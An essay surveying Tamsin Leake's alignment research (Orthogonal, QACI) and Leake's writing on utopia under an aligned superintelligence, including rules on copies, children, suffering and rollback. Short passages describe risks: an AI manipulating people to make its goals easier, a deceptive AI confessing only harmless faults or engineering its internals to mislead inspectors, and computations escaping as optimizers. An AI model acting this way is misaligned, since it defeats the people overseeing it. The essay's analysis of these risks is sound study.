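# Tamsin Leake on utopia and values after aligned superintelligence

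## Who Tamsin Leake is and what they wrote about a good future

Tamsin Leake, who also writes as carado, is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers would want them to have. Leake works in agent foundations, a mathematical part of the field that studies what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Leake is best known for question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI, pronounced "quashy"), a proposal for defining an AI's goal mathematically by what a person would answer after reflection. They have also written about what life should be like if alignment succeeds. The main pieces, both published on Leake's personal blog, are a short story, *everything is okay*, and a set of proposed rules, "∀V: A Utopia For Ever" (∀ is the logical symbol for "for all").

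### The research and the organisation

In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a European non-profit of the same name for agent foundations research, with QACI as its "foremost agenda for the moment". Leake founded the organisation and had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity's future. Leake wanted to develop an alignment method that would still hold for a superintelligence, and expected significant progress in "months to years". Other organisations might restrain their AI systems to buy time for such research, and Leake wanted Orthogonal to do it.

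Orthogonal was founded in the spring of 2023 or shortly before, since *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), posted on 5 May, described it as recently announced. The post divides the work into writing a mathematical goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and designing an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. QACI, Leake's candidate for the goal, is a procedure for finding out what a good world contains.

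More detailed accounts later came from Orthogonal. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson built up the mathematics from the bottom and believed they had most of the critical details in place. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake explained the same formalization and the reasons for it through a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series.

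In November 2024, in comments on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work appeared, Leake mentioned a newer attempt than QACI, called ESP, which they thought had also superseded some work on a second version of QACI. They did not think the project was far along, and wrote that "it feels like we've barely tried" to formalize such goals by hand. The founding announcement had been much more confident.

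Leake's work since then is harder to trace. In March 2026 the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical research, still listed Leake as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, in the same words as in 2024. Orthogonal's donation page that month still carried the text of the founding announcement. In April 2026 the top post on Leake's LessWrong list was about ways an AI's starting assumptions about the world could go wrong, and it seems to have been on the list already in November 2024. These old pages are poor evidence that Orthogonal is active, but its silence is also poor evidence that it has stopped, because Leake worried from the start about findings that could do harm by spreading. Leake called unlisted posts, which a reader can open only with the link, a reasonable default for publication. The donation page's version of that sentence uses the stricter word "locked".

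### Ideas the writings take for granted

An aligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people and has the goals its makers would want it to have. Leake's utopian writing starts from a world that already has one, and Leake sees few other futures in which anyone survives. "Either we die or we get a utopia", Leake wrote while arguing that wealth from before superintelligence is unlikely to matter after it.

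Leake argues against a middle outcome in which a world with powerful AI carries on with its problems half solved. Over a long enough time, they say, a problem either grows until it destroys everything, which is "just extinction, but slower", or stays small enough for aligned superintelligences and coordinated people to stamp it out. It would have to keep a very fragile balance to last forever in the middle. The argument is reasonable for problems like disease or war, where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. It is less convincing for disputes over whether something is a problem at all, such as whether people in utopia may create new people, which was the first thing a reader of Leake's story asked about.

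Leake takes seriously the possibility of a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for a single agent with enough power to decide how the whole world goes. One of Leake's posts opens with the heads of two AI companies racing to build a superintelligence that would take over the universe and satisfy its builder's values. Another opens by rejecting the idea, which history seems to support, that power, economics and politics determine the future. Leake thinks almost all of what the future contains depends on which of two engineering problems people solve. If so, choosing rules for everybody is no longer just a hypothetical exercise in philosophy, because some agent will be able to impose them.

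Leake uses the name Elua for the benevolent superintelligence that looks after the world. The name almost certainly comes from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander took Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used him to represent competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value to keep up. He contrasted Moloch with Elua, a god of flowers, free love and soft and fragile things, named after a deity in Jacqueline Carey's fantasy novels. Alexander hoped that a superintelligence with human values could permanently end this competition.

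Leake also refers to Moloch, writing that even if AI does not kill us, we may get "eaten by various moloch" before we can solve our problems at a safe pace. Alexander's Elua personifies human values, whereas Leake's is the machine, which people can ask for help and trust with a standing instruction. Readers of *everything is okay* adopted this usage, and one wrote of an "almost Elua", a system close to that ideal which they still would not fully trust.

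A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Leake does not limit the term to humans, and wrote that if some of the AIs around at the time turn out to be moral patients, they should get a fair share of the future like the others. To work out a fair share, Leake would ask how much influence each moral patient would have had if abuse and seizing power brought no advantage. An AI that wants paperclips would then get some, but fewer than it could get by murdering people, and Leake applies the same reasoning to Vladimir Putin. Leake also counts the dead. An imitation of a person that has no interests of its own is not a moral patient, and some of Leake's suggestions for utopia depend on Elua being able to build such imitations and distinguish them from moral patients.

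Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, proposed it in 2004 as the goal of an AI. CEV is attractive because the builders do not need to know what a good future contains if they can specify whose thinking would find out if carried far enough. Leake describes both QACI and ESP as attempts to put CEV into mathematics, and values CEV above all as "a way to have infinite time to solve the necessary problems".

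The long reflection is also meant to give people time, in this case an extended period to think about what is valuable before anyone does anything irreversible. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who brought the phrase into use, thought humanity might do this over generations once it was safe from catastrophe. Leake does not expect that safety to come first, and wrote that in the real world "eventually OpenAI or someone else kills everyone". Leake therefore put the reflection inside the definition of the AI's goal, as a calculation of what a person would conclude if they could think for as long as they needed.

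### The texts and what they can show

These are the writings that bear on Leake's idea of a good future, with their dates as closely as the public record fixes them.

| Text | Kind | Date | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "∀V: A Utopia For Ever" | Proposed rules | Before Leake's replies about the story | Leake's blog |
| *everything is okay* | Short story | No date on the LessWrong copy | Appeared on Leake's blog; text gone from LessWrong |
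| Leake's replies under the story | Answers to readers | No date on the LessWrong copy | LessWrong, visible in July 2026 |
| The original QACI proposal | Research post | Before the founding of Orthogonal | LessWrong |
| carado on the theory of change | Research strategy | 5 May 2023 | LessWrong |
| Leake and Persson on the formal goal | Mathematics | After the founding of Orthogonal | LessWrong |
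| Leake's Evangelion dialogue | Explanation in dialogue | After the founding of Orthogonal | Alignment Forum |
| Leake's comments on CEV and moral patients | Answers to other researchers | By November 2024 | LessWrong |

The story is the hardest of these to find. In July 2026 its LessWrong page showed only the title, a line marking it as fiction, an error message where the text should have been, and the comments. The error probably means that Leake had deleted the post or moved it back to drafts. The other place to look is Leake's own blog. Because the text is missing from LessWrong, Leake's comments there matter more than an author's comments usually would.

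A commenter liked *everything is okay* but thought that, as a concrete proposal for a utopia, it lacked the most important part, the rules for creating descendants. Leake answered that the story was "a specific focus for what part of utopia i'd like to live in", and sent the commenter to ∀V for the rules. The absence of children from the story therefore reflects Leake having no great wish for any at the moment, and readers should not infer a policy from it.

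Elsewhere, Leake distinguished a person's values about what the entire cosmos should be like from their values about where they would want to live or, in a utopia of uploaded minds that works like the internet, "what servers does one want to hang out on". Leake tentatively called these global and personal values. The story is evidence of Leake's personal values, or what they long for. The evidence of their global values is in ∀V, where Leake had to decide what to allow or forbid for people who long for something else.

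Even a rule is imperfect evidence of Leake's ideal. ∀V allows new persons only as copies of existing ones. Under *everything is okay*, Leake explained that children are "too hard for me to figure out" and suggested that an Elua with more freedom to act might find a way. A reader who had only the rule might have mistaken this limit in Leake's understanding for a moral objection to children.

Leake's forum replies are useful because they show why Leake holds a position and how firmly. In one, Leake considered when it might make sense to ban certain experiments on one's own mind in advance, offered a possible reason for such a ban, and added in brackets that they suspected they did not really believe it. Published proposals seldom include that kind of doubt. But the replies are quick answers to readers' questions, and it would be unwise to treat each one as a settled view.

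The research posts are about how an AI could arrive at the right goal, and they contain little about daily life in utopia. They are the best evidence of what Leake would rather leave open than decide now.

Leake's own theory of value is another reason to be cautious with all of these texts. Leake describes terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, as values the person would never want to lose or change. All other values are instrumental, means to those ends, and may change freely. But Leake adds that real people are not coherent enough to have fixed terminal values. Their values drift, and they do not distinguish well between what they want for itself and what they want as a means. Leake presumably does not claim to be an exception, so a wish in the story or a prohibition in ∀V may be something Leake would keep after any amount of thought, or a means that looked good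 when they wrote it down.

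## The story "everything is okay" and whether such a life would be worth living

LessWrong no longer carries the text of *everything is okay*, but some details survive in the comments. Leake wrote it in lowercase, which puzzled at least one reader. The story includes Elua and a passage about mindmelding, the joining of minds. A commenter who distrusts powerful systems would accept an "Elua which is as good as you depicted". The life Leake described was probably fairly human in scale, since another commenter wished for "biblically accurate angels" playing incomprehensible games in 24 dimensions.

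Several readers found the story moving. One thought about it from time to time and felt a longing, as if they had lost this world long ago and were trying to get back to it. Another wrote "right in the existential anxiety". But the story has not become a standard example of the genre. *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a LessWrong post, urges people who hope for a utopia through AI to think about what it would look like. It lists ten attempts, including Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, but does not include Leake's story.

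A commenter who wanted personal utopias to become a trend on LessWrong agreed with Leake that writing them "feels important", partly because they might help a future AI. This fits Leake's view of alignment. Leake once explained that if all they wanted was to go on a rollercoaster, an AI aligned to them would want Tamsin Leake to go on a rollercoaster, rather than wanting to ride one itself. Such an AI has to know what particular people want for themselves, and a story about the life someone wants is one way to tell it.

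It is a poor way to find out what anyone else wants, and Leake offered the story only as the part of utopia where they would like to live. In *Interview with Alicorn on how story conflict is optional*, the fiction writer Alicorn told Ozy that utopia should have space for casual sex and drugs but be "roomier than that", since a vision that revolves around them has no obvious place for woodworkers, sports fans or live-action role-players. Leake's story avoids this complaint if the rest of the world has room for people with other tastes. Leake left that to ∀V, which does not have room for everything, since it allows no children.

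### Being confident that other people are okay

One reader quoted a line in which the narrator is pretty confident that "whatever the situation, somehow, they are okay". The reader had to read it three times and wondered whether the sentence was finished. They had speculated a lot about how things might end but had never come close to picturing everyone being okay. They could picture being confident of it, though, just as they could, without seeing the board, expect the Norwegian chess champion Magnus Carlsen to win a game. They found the feeling destabilising but also useful to "backchain from", meaning to work backwards from the desired outcome to what would have to be true for it to happen.

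People trust Carlsen to win because he has beaten strong players for many years and because the rules of chess settle what a win is. Someone who had lived under Elua for decades might have a similar record to go on, though a reader today has none. The second reason is harder to apply to Elua, however much time passes, because no rule settles what being okay means. Two friends can disagree about whether a third is all right, and the third can be wrong about it too. So the narrator has to trust both Elua's judgement of what being okay means for people in situations the narrator cannot picture and its ability to bring that about.

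The confidence also has to be correct. A person could have the same peace of mind if Elua simply made them stop worrying, and I doubt many readers would long for that.

Leake also seems unwilling to settle for pleasant experiences alone. When choosing a name for the values people have about their own lives, Leake rejected "experiential" because a person can also want contact with reality for themselves. In ordinary life, it would be complacent to be sure, as the story's narrator is, that distant strangers are fine, because some of them plainly are not. The narrator can stop worrying with a clear conscience only if something competent is looking after those strangers.

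### Boredom and pointlessness

One commenter wrote under *everything is okay*, "It sounds very unchallenging. Perhaps boring. Pointless." The commenter added that most utopias sound that way to them. Leake replied that there are probably many challenges for people who want them. Leake said they would personally be "just fine" with little challenges such as video games, "at least for a while", and might go back to designing video games, which they had enjoyed as a challenge.

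Complaints like this are common. The essay *how the ethisizer almost broke story* discusses Yudkowsky's "Serious Stories" (2009), in which he wrote that every utopia so far has been, to some degree, "a place where you wouldn't actually want to live". Yudkowsky also noted that writing manuals treat conflict as essential. Some of the trouble may therefore come from fiction, since a week in which nothing goes wrong can be very good to live through but makes a bad plot. But the commenter doubted the life as well as the story, and that doubt contains two complaints that need different answers.

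Leake deals fairly well with boredom. Many people spend thousands of hours on games with nothing at stake because the difficulty holds their interest. The weak point is "for a while", because Leake's utopia has backups of people, so a life there could be extremely long. Nobody knows whether games, or anything else, would hold a person's interest for ten thousand years. Elua could perhaps remove the boredom directly. A reader recommended Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", about a man who can adjust what gives him pleasure, and Leake thought it "pretty good". But someone who worries that life in utopia would be pointless would hardly be reassured to learn that they could be altered not to mind.

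Another reader responded to that worry by asking where it comes from. They used to find self-imposed challenges "artificial", so they could be happy only if something or someone else supplied the difficulty. They had come to dislike this attitude as infantilising. They did not want their satisfaction to depend on "irreducible ignorance", and they liked being responsible for themselves.

Marathons support this reader's view, since they show that chosen challenges can be as hard as any others. Nobody needs anyone to run 42 kilometres, but runners do not feel that the distance is fake. A sceptic could answer that a runner cannot make the last ten kilometres disappear, whereas a person in utopia could always ask Elua to finish the job. But that person could also tell Elua beforehand to refuse. And if someone wants to solve a problem themselves, an AI aligned to them in the sense of Leake's rollercoaster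 example would not tell them the solution.

The same reader had a second, more speculative argument. Brains learn from reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards, and the reader suspected that this has grown into broad habits that shape how people imagine their future. If so, a utopia may seem flat in description because the description holds no surprises, and the flatness would be poor evidence of what living there is like. But a brain that learns from surprise might also find living a fully predictable life flat, so Elua would have to leave people some surprises.

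A third commenter proposed a "rat race done right", in which the AI gives everyone the perfect challenge for them each day. People who do well at work get more responsibility, those who feel uninspired get a break, and when a relationship becomes too intense, other duties shrink. The commenter thought the present world already works a little like this, except that nobody benevolent does the calculating and far too many people get more than they can handle. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unchosen hardship gives life its point, because hardship that comes by luck is very badly distributed. The proposal would also suit people who cannot take challenges they set themselves seriously. But other people could not rely on someone whose responsibilities shrink whenever they are tired, unless Elua quietly does the rest.

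The replies work for people who want to be challenged and to get better at things, but much less well for people who want to be needed, meaning that somebody would be badly off if they failed. Leake's utopia would have little of that, which is a real loss for a nurse or a parent who has built a life around it. It is also awkward to ask for, because other people would have to stay in trouble. Being wanted is easier to preserve. Elua may be able to build a flawless imitation of a friend, but a person who values contact with reality will still prefer the friend, and someone who designs a game still has players to please.

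A different reader had felt "bummed out" because a utopia after superintelligence would "render my achievements meaningless". They felt less so after reading the story, though they did not explain why, and Leake does not seem to have answered. Chess offers some comfort here too. Carlsen became world champion in 2013, sixteen years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, and hardly anyone thinks less of his title because a machine could have beaten him. AI could more easily diminish achievements that people value for their results. A researcher who spent thirty years on a disease may find it hard to watch an AI cure it in an afternoon. The researcher would lose the prospect of helping more patients, but any they had already helped would still have got better sooner.

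### Friends or Elua

The longest exchange under *everything is okay* began with the case of people who alter their own minds, go mad and suffer terribly. One reader proposed that each person name a few trusted people in advance, such as a partner, mother and best friend. If all of them agreed, they could restore the person from an earlier copy, even against that person's will at the time. They could also wake the earlier copy temporarily to make the final decision.

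Leake worried about what would happen if the friends disagreed and the suffering went on. Leake also pointed out that a past self is a third party like the others, though a very close one, and that a person could "simply trust Elua with" any instruction they would trust friends to carry out.

The reader conceded that two votes out of three might be enough and that trusting Elua would work too. But they could not foresee every situation in which they would want to be rescued, so they wanted someone with judgement. They also thought it likely enough that there would be no Elua, or only an "almost Elua". By default they distrusted "centralized systems with enormous power". Leake also tends to dislike such systems, but held that "a correctly aligned superintelligence would surely be trustable with anything of the sort". At the very least, it would know how it could fail and tell people.

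Leake gave the fuller reasoning in an argument with someone who expected AI systems to drift towards whatever conditions suit machines, until people could no longer live in them. Leake replied that a sufficiently aligned and intelligent AI would see this danger, want to avoid it, and choose another policy. If nothing else worked, it would shut down itself and every other AI. It could also design a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted more or less until the end of the universe. Leake's exemption for Elua therefore depends on believing that an AI can be aligned enough to want to avoid such failures and capable enough to avoid them, and that people can build such an AI before AI does irreversible damage.

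These beliefs do answer the usual objections to central power. Rulers go bad because power changes them or because they were only pretending to have ideals, and Leake has considered both explanations. Neither would apply to an AI that keeps its goals and really has the right ones. But this is close to true by definition, since an AI that abused its position would not count as correctly aligned. It doesn't help people living under an AI tell whether theirs is an Elua or an almost Elua. The AI's openness about its faults would not settle the matter, because a deceptive system could confess to a few harmless ones. People could not rely on examining its internals either. When discussing this kind of examination, Leake worried that a powerful AI might have engineered its internals to manipulate whoever looked.

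The reader and Leake agree about a perfect Elua. They disagree about how likely an imperfect one is to leave people alive and free enough for their friends to matter. Leake expects either extinction or utopia, so a backup plan for anything in between would have little use. The reader thinks an outcome in between is likely enough to prepare for. Even then, the friends could help only if the imperfect Elua let them, because a system that runs the world could overrule three people as easily as one. This makes the plan weaker protection against a bad AI, but it is still a sensible precaution against a benevolent one that sometimes misjudges people. Leake's reply doesn't rule out naming friends as well.

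## The rules of ∀V for new persons, altered minds and suffering

In the replies under *everything is okay*, Leake held firm that nobody may create a child or enter a sufficiently bad hell. Leake would otherwise "let people do stuff by default" when they alter their own minds, and step in only when something goes wrong.

### Copies but no children

∀V allows new persons to be created only as copies. A reader asked whether Leake's utopia would therefore contain a lot of people who badly want families but whom Elua forces to go without. Leake said yes, for anyone whose wish no alternative could satisfy, and suggested some alternatives.

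Suppose a couple want to raise a daughter. Elua could create a merged version of their minds, which would presumably start out as capable of making decisions as they are. The merged mind would state its preferences in advance, which might include a certain kind of upbringing or learning at sixteen how it came to exist. It would then agree to modify itself until it was "reasonably childlike", and the couple would raise it.

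The parents would get much of what parents want: a child who takes after them both, needs them and grows up. But this daughter would begin as an edited mixture of the two of them, whereas a baby starts from nothing, with no opinion about being born. For some parents, meeting a complete stranger is much of the appeal. If the daughter kept the merged mind's character and memories, she would hardly be a child, but if she kept almost nothing, it is hard to see in what sense she had agreed to anything.

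Leake also suggested putting a fake mind, one that is not a moral patient, in the child's body until a certain age, when the merged mind would replace it. This would prevent the suffering caused by nightmares, earaches and the parents' early mistakes, but also the enjoyment of things like bedtime stories. Parents who knew that nobody was experiencing their child's life might find those years unbearable. The merged mind would start with no childhood, or with memories of one that nobody had experienced.

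The fake mind would have to behave like a small child without having interests of its own, and nobody knows whether that is possible. In *let's stick with the term "moral patient"*, Leake asks people not to say "conscious" or "sentient" when they mean moral patients. Those words are hard to define, and people might decide on reflection that being a moral patient depends on something else. That uncertainty makes it risky to assume that a mind could convincingly imitate a toddler without being a moral patient.

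In *carado's shortform*, a page of short posts, Leake is more confident about AI, and expects an aligned AI to make itself as much of a moral patient as people want. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, replied that if current AIs are moral patients, it may be impossible to build highly capable ones that are not. A fake toddler needs fewer abilities than those systems but has to be much more like a person, so Dai's worry seems at least as serious for fake toddlers. Elua might know whether one can be made that is not a moral patient, but the couple would have to trust its answer.

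### Who would be glad to exist

Leake did not explain what makes children too hard. The reason may be that a baby cannot agree to what is going to happen to it. Leake was willing to consider the merged mind, which can agree, even though it is not strictly a copy of anyone.

Some people think this problem rules out having children even now. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) sets out their argument: it is wrong to impose great risks on people without their consent, a life may turn out very badly, and nobody can ask a child beforehand. Pruss also gives the obvious reply that parents already consent to medical treatment on a child's behalf, so they could consent to the child's existence too. The comparison is imperfect because a sick child will be worse off without treatment, while not conceiving a child leaves no child worse off.

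Leake's post *existential self-determination* addresses the problem by having an AI predict which future minds "would retroactively consent to exist". Leake writes that we should probably create only those. The prediction is fairly easy for copies. Leake is happy to exist and hopes that future selves with similar values will be too, so a copy of Leake would probably feel the same. Children are harder to predict, because a child's values have not formed when the parents decide, and upbringing will affect those values, including how glad the child is to be alive.

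An Elua that could predict this reliably would allow some children to be created, while the rule in ∀V forbids them all. The ban makes most sense as a stopgap by someone who cannot make the prediction. It is hard on people who want families, but the alternative is to risk creating people who would rather not have existed, and the couple can at least be consulted about their loss.

The same post undermines the idea of a copy, because its basic unit is the "moral-patient-instant", a moral patient at a single moment, rather than a person who lasts through time. Each instant has wishes about which others should come next. Leake's present self wants something like a future Leake to exist, may want some other minds to exist, and wants everyone else to have just as much say. The AI weighs these wishes against the computing power they would take and conflicts between people, then creates the next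 set of instants. Leake admits it is unclear how the AI would work out each instant's values.

On this view, staying alive until tomorrow and having a child are the same sort of event because both create a moral-patient-instant that could not consent to existing beforehand. Copies differ from children only in how closely they resemble someone who already exists, and resemblance comes in degrees. When discussing resurrection, Leake expected that a version of themselves rebuilt from incomplete evidence would probably be quite different inside, and thought it should not quite count as the same person. A strict "only copies" rule might therefore stop Elua from bringing back people's grandparents.

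Leake also suspects that every meaningful value can be expressed as a preference about which moral-patient-instants should exist. If so, nobody could want the Moon to be green when no one is looking. At most, they could want everyone to perceive a green Moon, which Elua can arrange without changing the Moon. But the couple want another moral patient to exist, so Elua cannot satisfy them with a fake mind that only makes them perceive a daughter.

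### A hell that nobody may choose

Leake states the limit on suffering as "sorry, you can't go to sufficiently bad hell", which applies even to people who want to go. This is stricter than the list of values in the shortform, where Leake wants moral patients to have freedom, diversity and art, and to avoid "excessive unconsented suffering". The word "unconsented" seems to allow suffering that people choose.

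Leake's view that a past self is a third party narrows the gap. On this view, a person who agrees on Monday to be in agony on Friday is agreeing on someone else's behalf, and the person in agony on Friday has not consented.

But the same reasoning weakens the plan for the couple. The merged mind is a past self of the childlike one, so its advance consent also comes from a third party. Leake could reply that a childhood with loving parents is nothing like hell, and that weaker consent is enough when the danger is small. Parents could say the same about an ordinary baby, particularly with Elua there to prevent the worst. The merged mind may still be easier to predict than a baby, but the difference is smaller than Leake's word "consentingly" suggests.

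A harder case is someone who alters themselves to approve of their own agony, and so consents to it at every moment. Leake's list of values would apparently allow this, but the limit on suffering would restrict very little if it gave way whenever the sufferer insisted on staying. If Leake means the limit literally, Elua has to override present consent at least sometimes. Leake gave no threshold for "sufficiently bad", so Elua would presumably also have to judge which suffering qualifies.

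There is a reasonable case for overriding people here, since minds that have altered themselves into insanity may be unable to ask for help and have nothing to offer in return. Leake would weigh people by moral patienthood, which they keep even if they go mad. Leake rejects the idea that altruism is just cooperation between agents who can be useful to each other, because such cooperation favours the powerful. However, an Elua with the wrong idea of suffering could overrule a person who is very strange but fine.

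### Trying things and rolling them back

The reader who wanted friends as a safeguard asked how the limit would work, and whether Elua would forbid some modifications. They suspected that some altered minds would be so alien that running them would be the only way to predict how they would turn out. They compared this to the halting problem in computer science, where no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

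The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people can predict what many particular programs will do. Elua could allow the changes it understands and refuse the rest. It could not safely test a change on a detailed simulation first, because the simulated mind might be a moral patient and suffer just as much. Leake takes this kind of risk seriously. One of their ideas for recovering the dead was to simulate the whole history of the world again, and they noted that this would be ruled out if it was unethical to repeat billions of years of wild animal suffering.

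Leake replied to the reader that letting people try things "with the possibility of rollback from backup, generally works". If someone seemed to be suffering too much, Elua would choose the ethically viable outcome closest to what that person would want, such as rolling them back to an earlier state or terminating them. Because the test is what the person would want, Elua could set aside what they say at the time.

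If a past self is a third party, the sufferer stops existing whether they are rolled back or ended, but rollback leaves somebody who resembles them and doesn't remember the suffering. That still matters a lot to the person's friends, and to the earlier self who hoped to have a future. Rollback doesn't undo the suffering that has already happened, so the policy depends on Elua noticing quickly.

Leake had never altered their own mind in a way that caused significant suffering, but had a friend who "kinda has". The friend took LSD and had a very bad time for the rest of the day. The friend now says they are glad to have been able to try it, though Leake thinks the friend on the day of the LSD "would strongly disagree". The trip passes the test of retroactive consent if the friend's later judgment counts rather than their judgment at the time, which would have required Elua to step in.

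Restoring the friend from that morning's backup would have been an odd way to help, because it would have erased the memory of the trip and, with it, the person who is now glad to have had it. Sobering the friend up would have ended the suffering and kept the memory, and Leake's wording allows this. Elua might also do nothing about a bad day that will end by itself. The example is much less useful for an altered mind that would go on suffering for a thousand years, because there may never be a later self who thinks it was worth it.

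Leake's tentative reason for banning some experiments in advance was that accidental suffering from unpredictable modifications might make up too large a share of all the time people experience. They doubted this reason because they are usually "more negative-utilitarian and less average-utilitarian than that". An average utilitarian judges a world by how well off people are on average, so may tolerate terrible outcomes if they are a small enough share of the total. A negative utilitarian gives priority to reducing suffering, and even a small share of a very large population can add up to a great deal of it.

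Suppose one experiment in a million leads to an hour of agony before anyone intervenes. A trillion experiments would then produce a million hours of agony, or more than a century. So Leake's leaning is a reason to ban dangerous experiments sooner, which weighs against letting people try things by default.

Despite that leaning, Leake went on record against building an AI that kills everyone, which someone very worried about suffering might consider in order to avoid the risk of an AI whose values require some people to suffer. They argued that this would not be worth it, because an AI aligned to values strongly opposed to suffering is likely enough and one whose values favor suffering is unlikely enough. Many people would instead object that killing everyone is wrong whatever the odds.

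The reader came to want serious modifications to take a lot of effort and happen gradually, so that people could check whether they were heading in the right direction. The reader also thought people might collectively forbid some changes. Going slowly is a precaution with few downsides, and it means that the person making each decision closely resembles the person who will live with it. But a mind could still approve a thousand small steps and arrive somewhere that the person who took the first one would have found horrifying.

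### Keeping the rules and still doing harm

An objection to a different utopia is relevant to Leake's rules, though its author was not discussing Leake. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggested giving everyone a separate utopia, with a few baseline rules such as a ban on unwanted torture. An AI called an Advocate would represent each person. Thomas Cederborg, a commenter who studies which goals would be safe to give an AI, argued that people would still get hurt even if the rules were perfectly enforced.

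In Cederborg's example, Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he thinks that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to being created, and it may not torture them. So it designs OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents. He suffers horribly, but only because of how his own mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified. The Advocate can make many slightly different OldSteves and keep them alive for a long time.

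Roko proposed a "cosmic block" that would stop Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists, but conceded that he had no fully satisfactory answer. He also pointed out that bans can have victims, because a ban on creating companions could deny life to some who would have led imperfect but good lives. Roko thought the neatest boundary was informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of a created being's existence is miserable.

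Leake's test of retroactive consent would not prevent the creation of OldSteve, because he is eager to exist. The limit on hell would work better, because it depends on how badly someone suffers, even if the suffering comes from within. But an Advocate could get around it by making a million OldSteves who each suffer slightly less than the limit. The limit applies to each person separately, so it would not restrict their total suffering, which would matter under Leake's negative-utilitarian leaning.

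Cederborg did not think closing such gaps one at a time would work, because an AI that wants to hurt Steve and is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules will find gaps they cannot. He would rather give each person influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. Leake's Elua is supposed to be aligned, so it would have no wish of its own to punish Steve. But Leake wants everyone to have an equal say in which minds come into existence, and that includes Bob, who would like OldSteve to exist.

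## Why Leake's alignment proposal leaves the content of utopia to reflection

QACI takes the AI's goal from a person's answer after reflection, so it contains none of the rules in ∀V. Its builders do not have to close every gap in a set of rules before they start, but they need to find a person whose thinking they can trust to determine the AI's goal.

### How an answer becomes a goal

The procedure begins in the real world, where a computer generates a large file of random data and a person opens it. In Leake's dialogue about the plan, the file is several gigabytes long, so the same data is unlikely to appear anywhere else. Leake calls this file the "question", though it contains no actual question. Its contents identify this event in a mathematical description of all possible worlds.

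The mathematics then replaces that file with another of the same length that contains a real request, such as "please return a good scoring function over actions". The person would notice that the file was not random, think about the request for a fixed time, and save an answer as another file. Leake's original proposal allowed a day for this, and the dialogue allows about a week. Nobody actually sends the person the request, so the AI has to work out what they would have written.

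No computer could calculate this exactly, since that would mean running the universe from its beginning. One of Leake's characters replies that people don't need to start from the Big Bang to guess whether a boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the Pope's uncle. That is a fair point about easy questions, but it is much harder to guess what someone would conclude after a long stretch of moral philosophy, and the person could not reliably predict it either. Leake relies on the AI becoming far better at such guesses than people are.

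The week has to be in the past because an AI that asked living people what they wanted would have a reason to manipulate them into wanting something easy. The AI cannot influence a week that ended before anyone switched it on. Leake also fixes the first request in advance, so the AI cannot choose a question that would mislead the person.

The person can answer with a goal or with another request to themselves. In simplified notation, let Q(x) be what the person would write after a week with the text x. If the first request is x₀, the first answer is Q(x₀), the second is Q(Q(x₀)), and so on, until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning the person has finished. The phrase is followed by a mathematical function that scores each action open to the AI between 0 and 1. The AI's only aim is to find an action with a high score.

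### A year inside one week

Suppose the person uses 52 of these intervals. Together they make a year of thought, but each covers the same week. The person starts each one exactly as they were when they first opened the file, and knows about the earlier intervals only from the notes. Leake compares this to a time loop.

This loop makes QACI a form of long reflection and of CEV. A year of thought in real time would give AI companies another year to build something fatal. In the loop, no more than a week ever passes in the outside world, however many rounds the person needs.

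If the person spent two days of each week reading notes, though, the 52 weeks would contain only 260 days of new thought, and fewer as the notes grew longer. The person would also never gain a year's experience. They could argue as long as they liked about whether people in utopia should have children, but could not raise a child or live with a decision for ten years and come to regret it. Many people change their minds about what matters through experience, and a text file would carry little of that experience from one round to the next.

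A truck might hit the person during one of the week-long intervals. Leake would guard against this with a branching network of many intervals, so that later ones can notice a missing or garbled answer and work from the others. This is a good defence against accidents, which are unlikely to happen in every interval, but it is much weaker against a bad idea that the person finds persuasive, because the same person is in every interval. Leake has admitted having no answer to strange ideas taking over the network, except that this seems unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

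The person may also ask for the results of enormous calculations. Adele Lopez, commenting on one of Leake's short posts, asked what would stop such a calculation from becoming an optimiser that tries to hack its way out. Leake replied that nothing fundamental would prevent this, and that the user has to be careful. Lopez thought this seemed like a big part of solving alignment. Leake then suggested never using the ability, or waiting until the researchers in the loop had proofs that their calculations were safe. Either way, the person needs to be both wise and very good at alignment research.

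The people in the loop may also be moral patients if the AI predicts them in enough detail, and each would stop existing when the week ended. Leake said that, as the user, they would probably be fine with this if it gave a better chance of saving the world, and that the AI could recreate those people later by repeating the calculation. But this consent would come from a past self, and Leake elsewhere treats past selves as third parties.

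### What the person should leave open

In the dialogue, the character Shinji objects that people's values change, so an AI that followed someone's past answer would freeze those values. Leake replies through the other characters that reasonable people do want to freeze some of their values, namely the meta-values that govern how their other values may change. For example, most people would not want to be able to turn into someone who wants everyone to suffer as much as possible.

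Leake expects a reasonable user to ask the AI for something like letting people reflect on their own values and continue doing philosophy so that they can work out how to resolve conflicts, rather than making everyone watch the most popular television show of 2023. In Leake's proposal, the builders can therefore leave the content of utopia to the user, who should leave most of it to everyone else.

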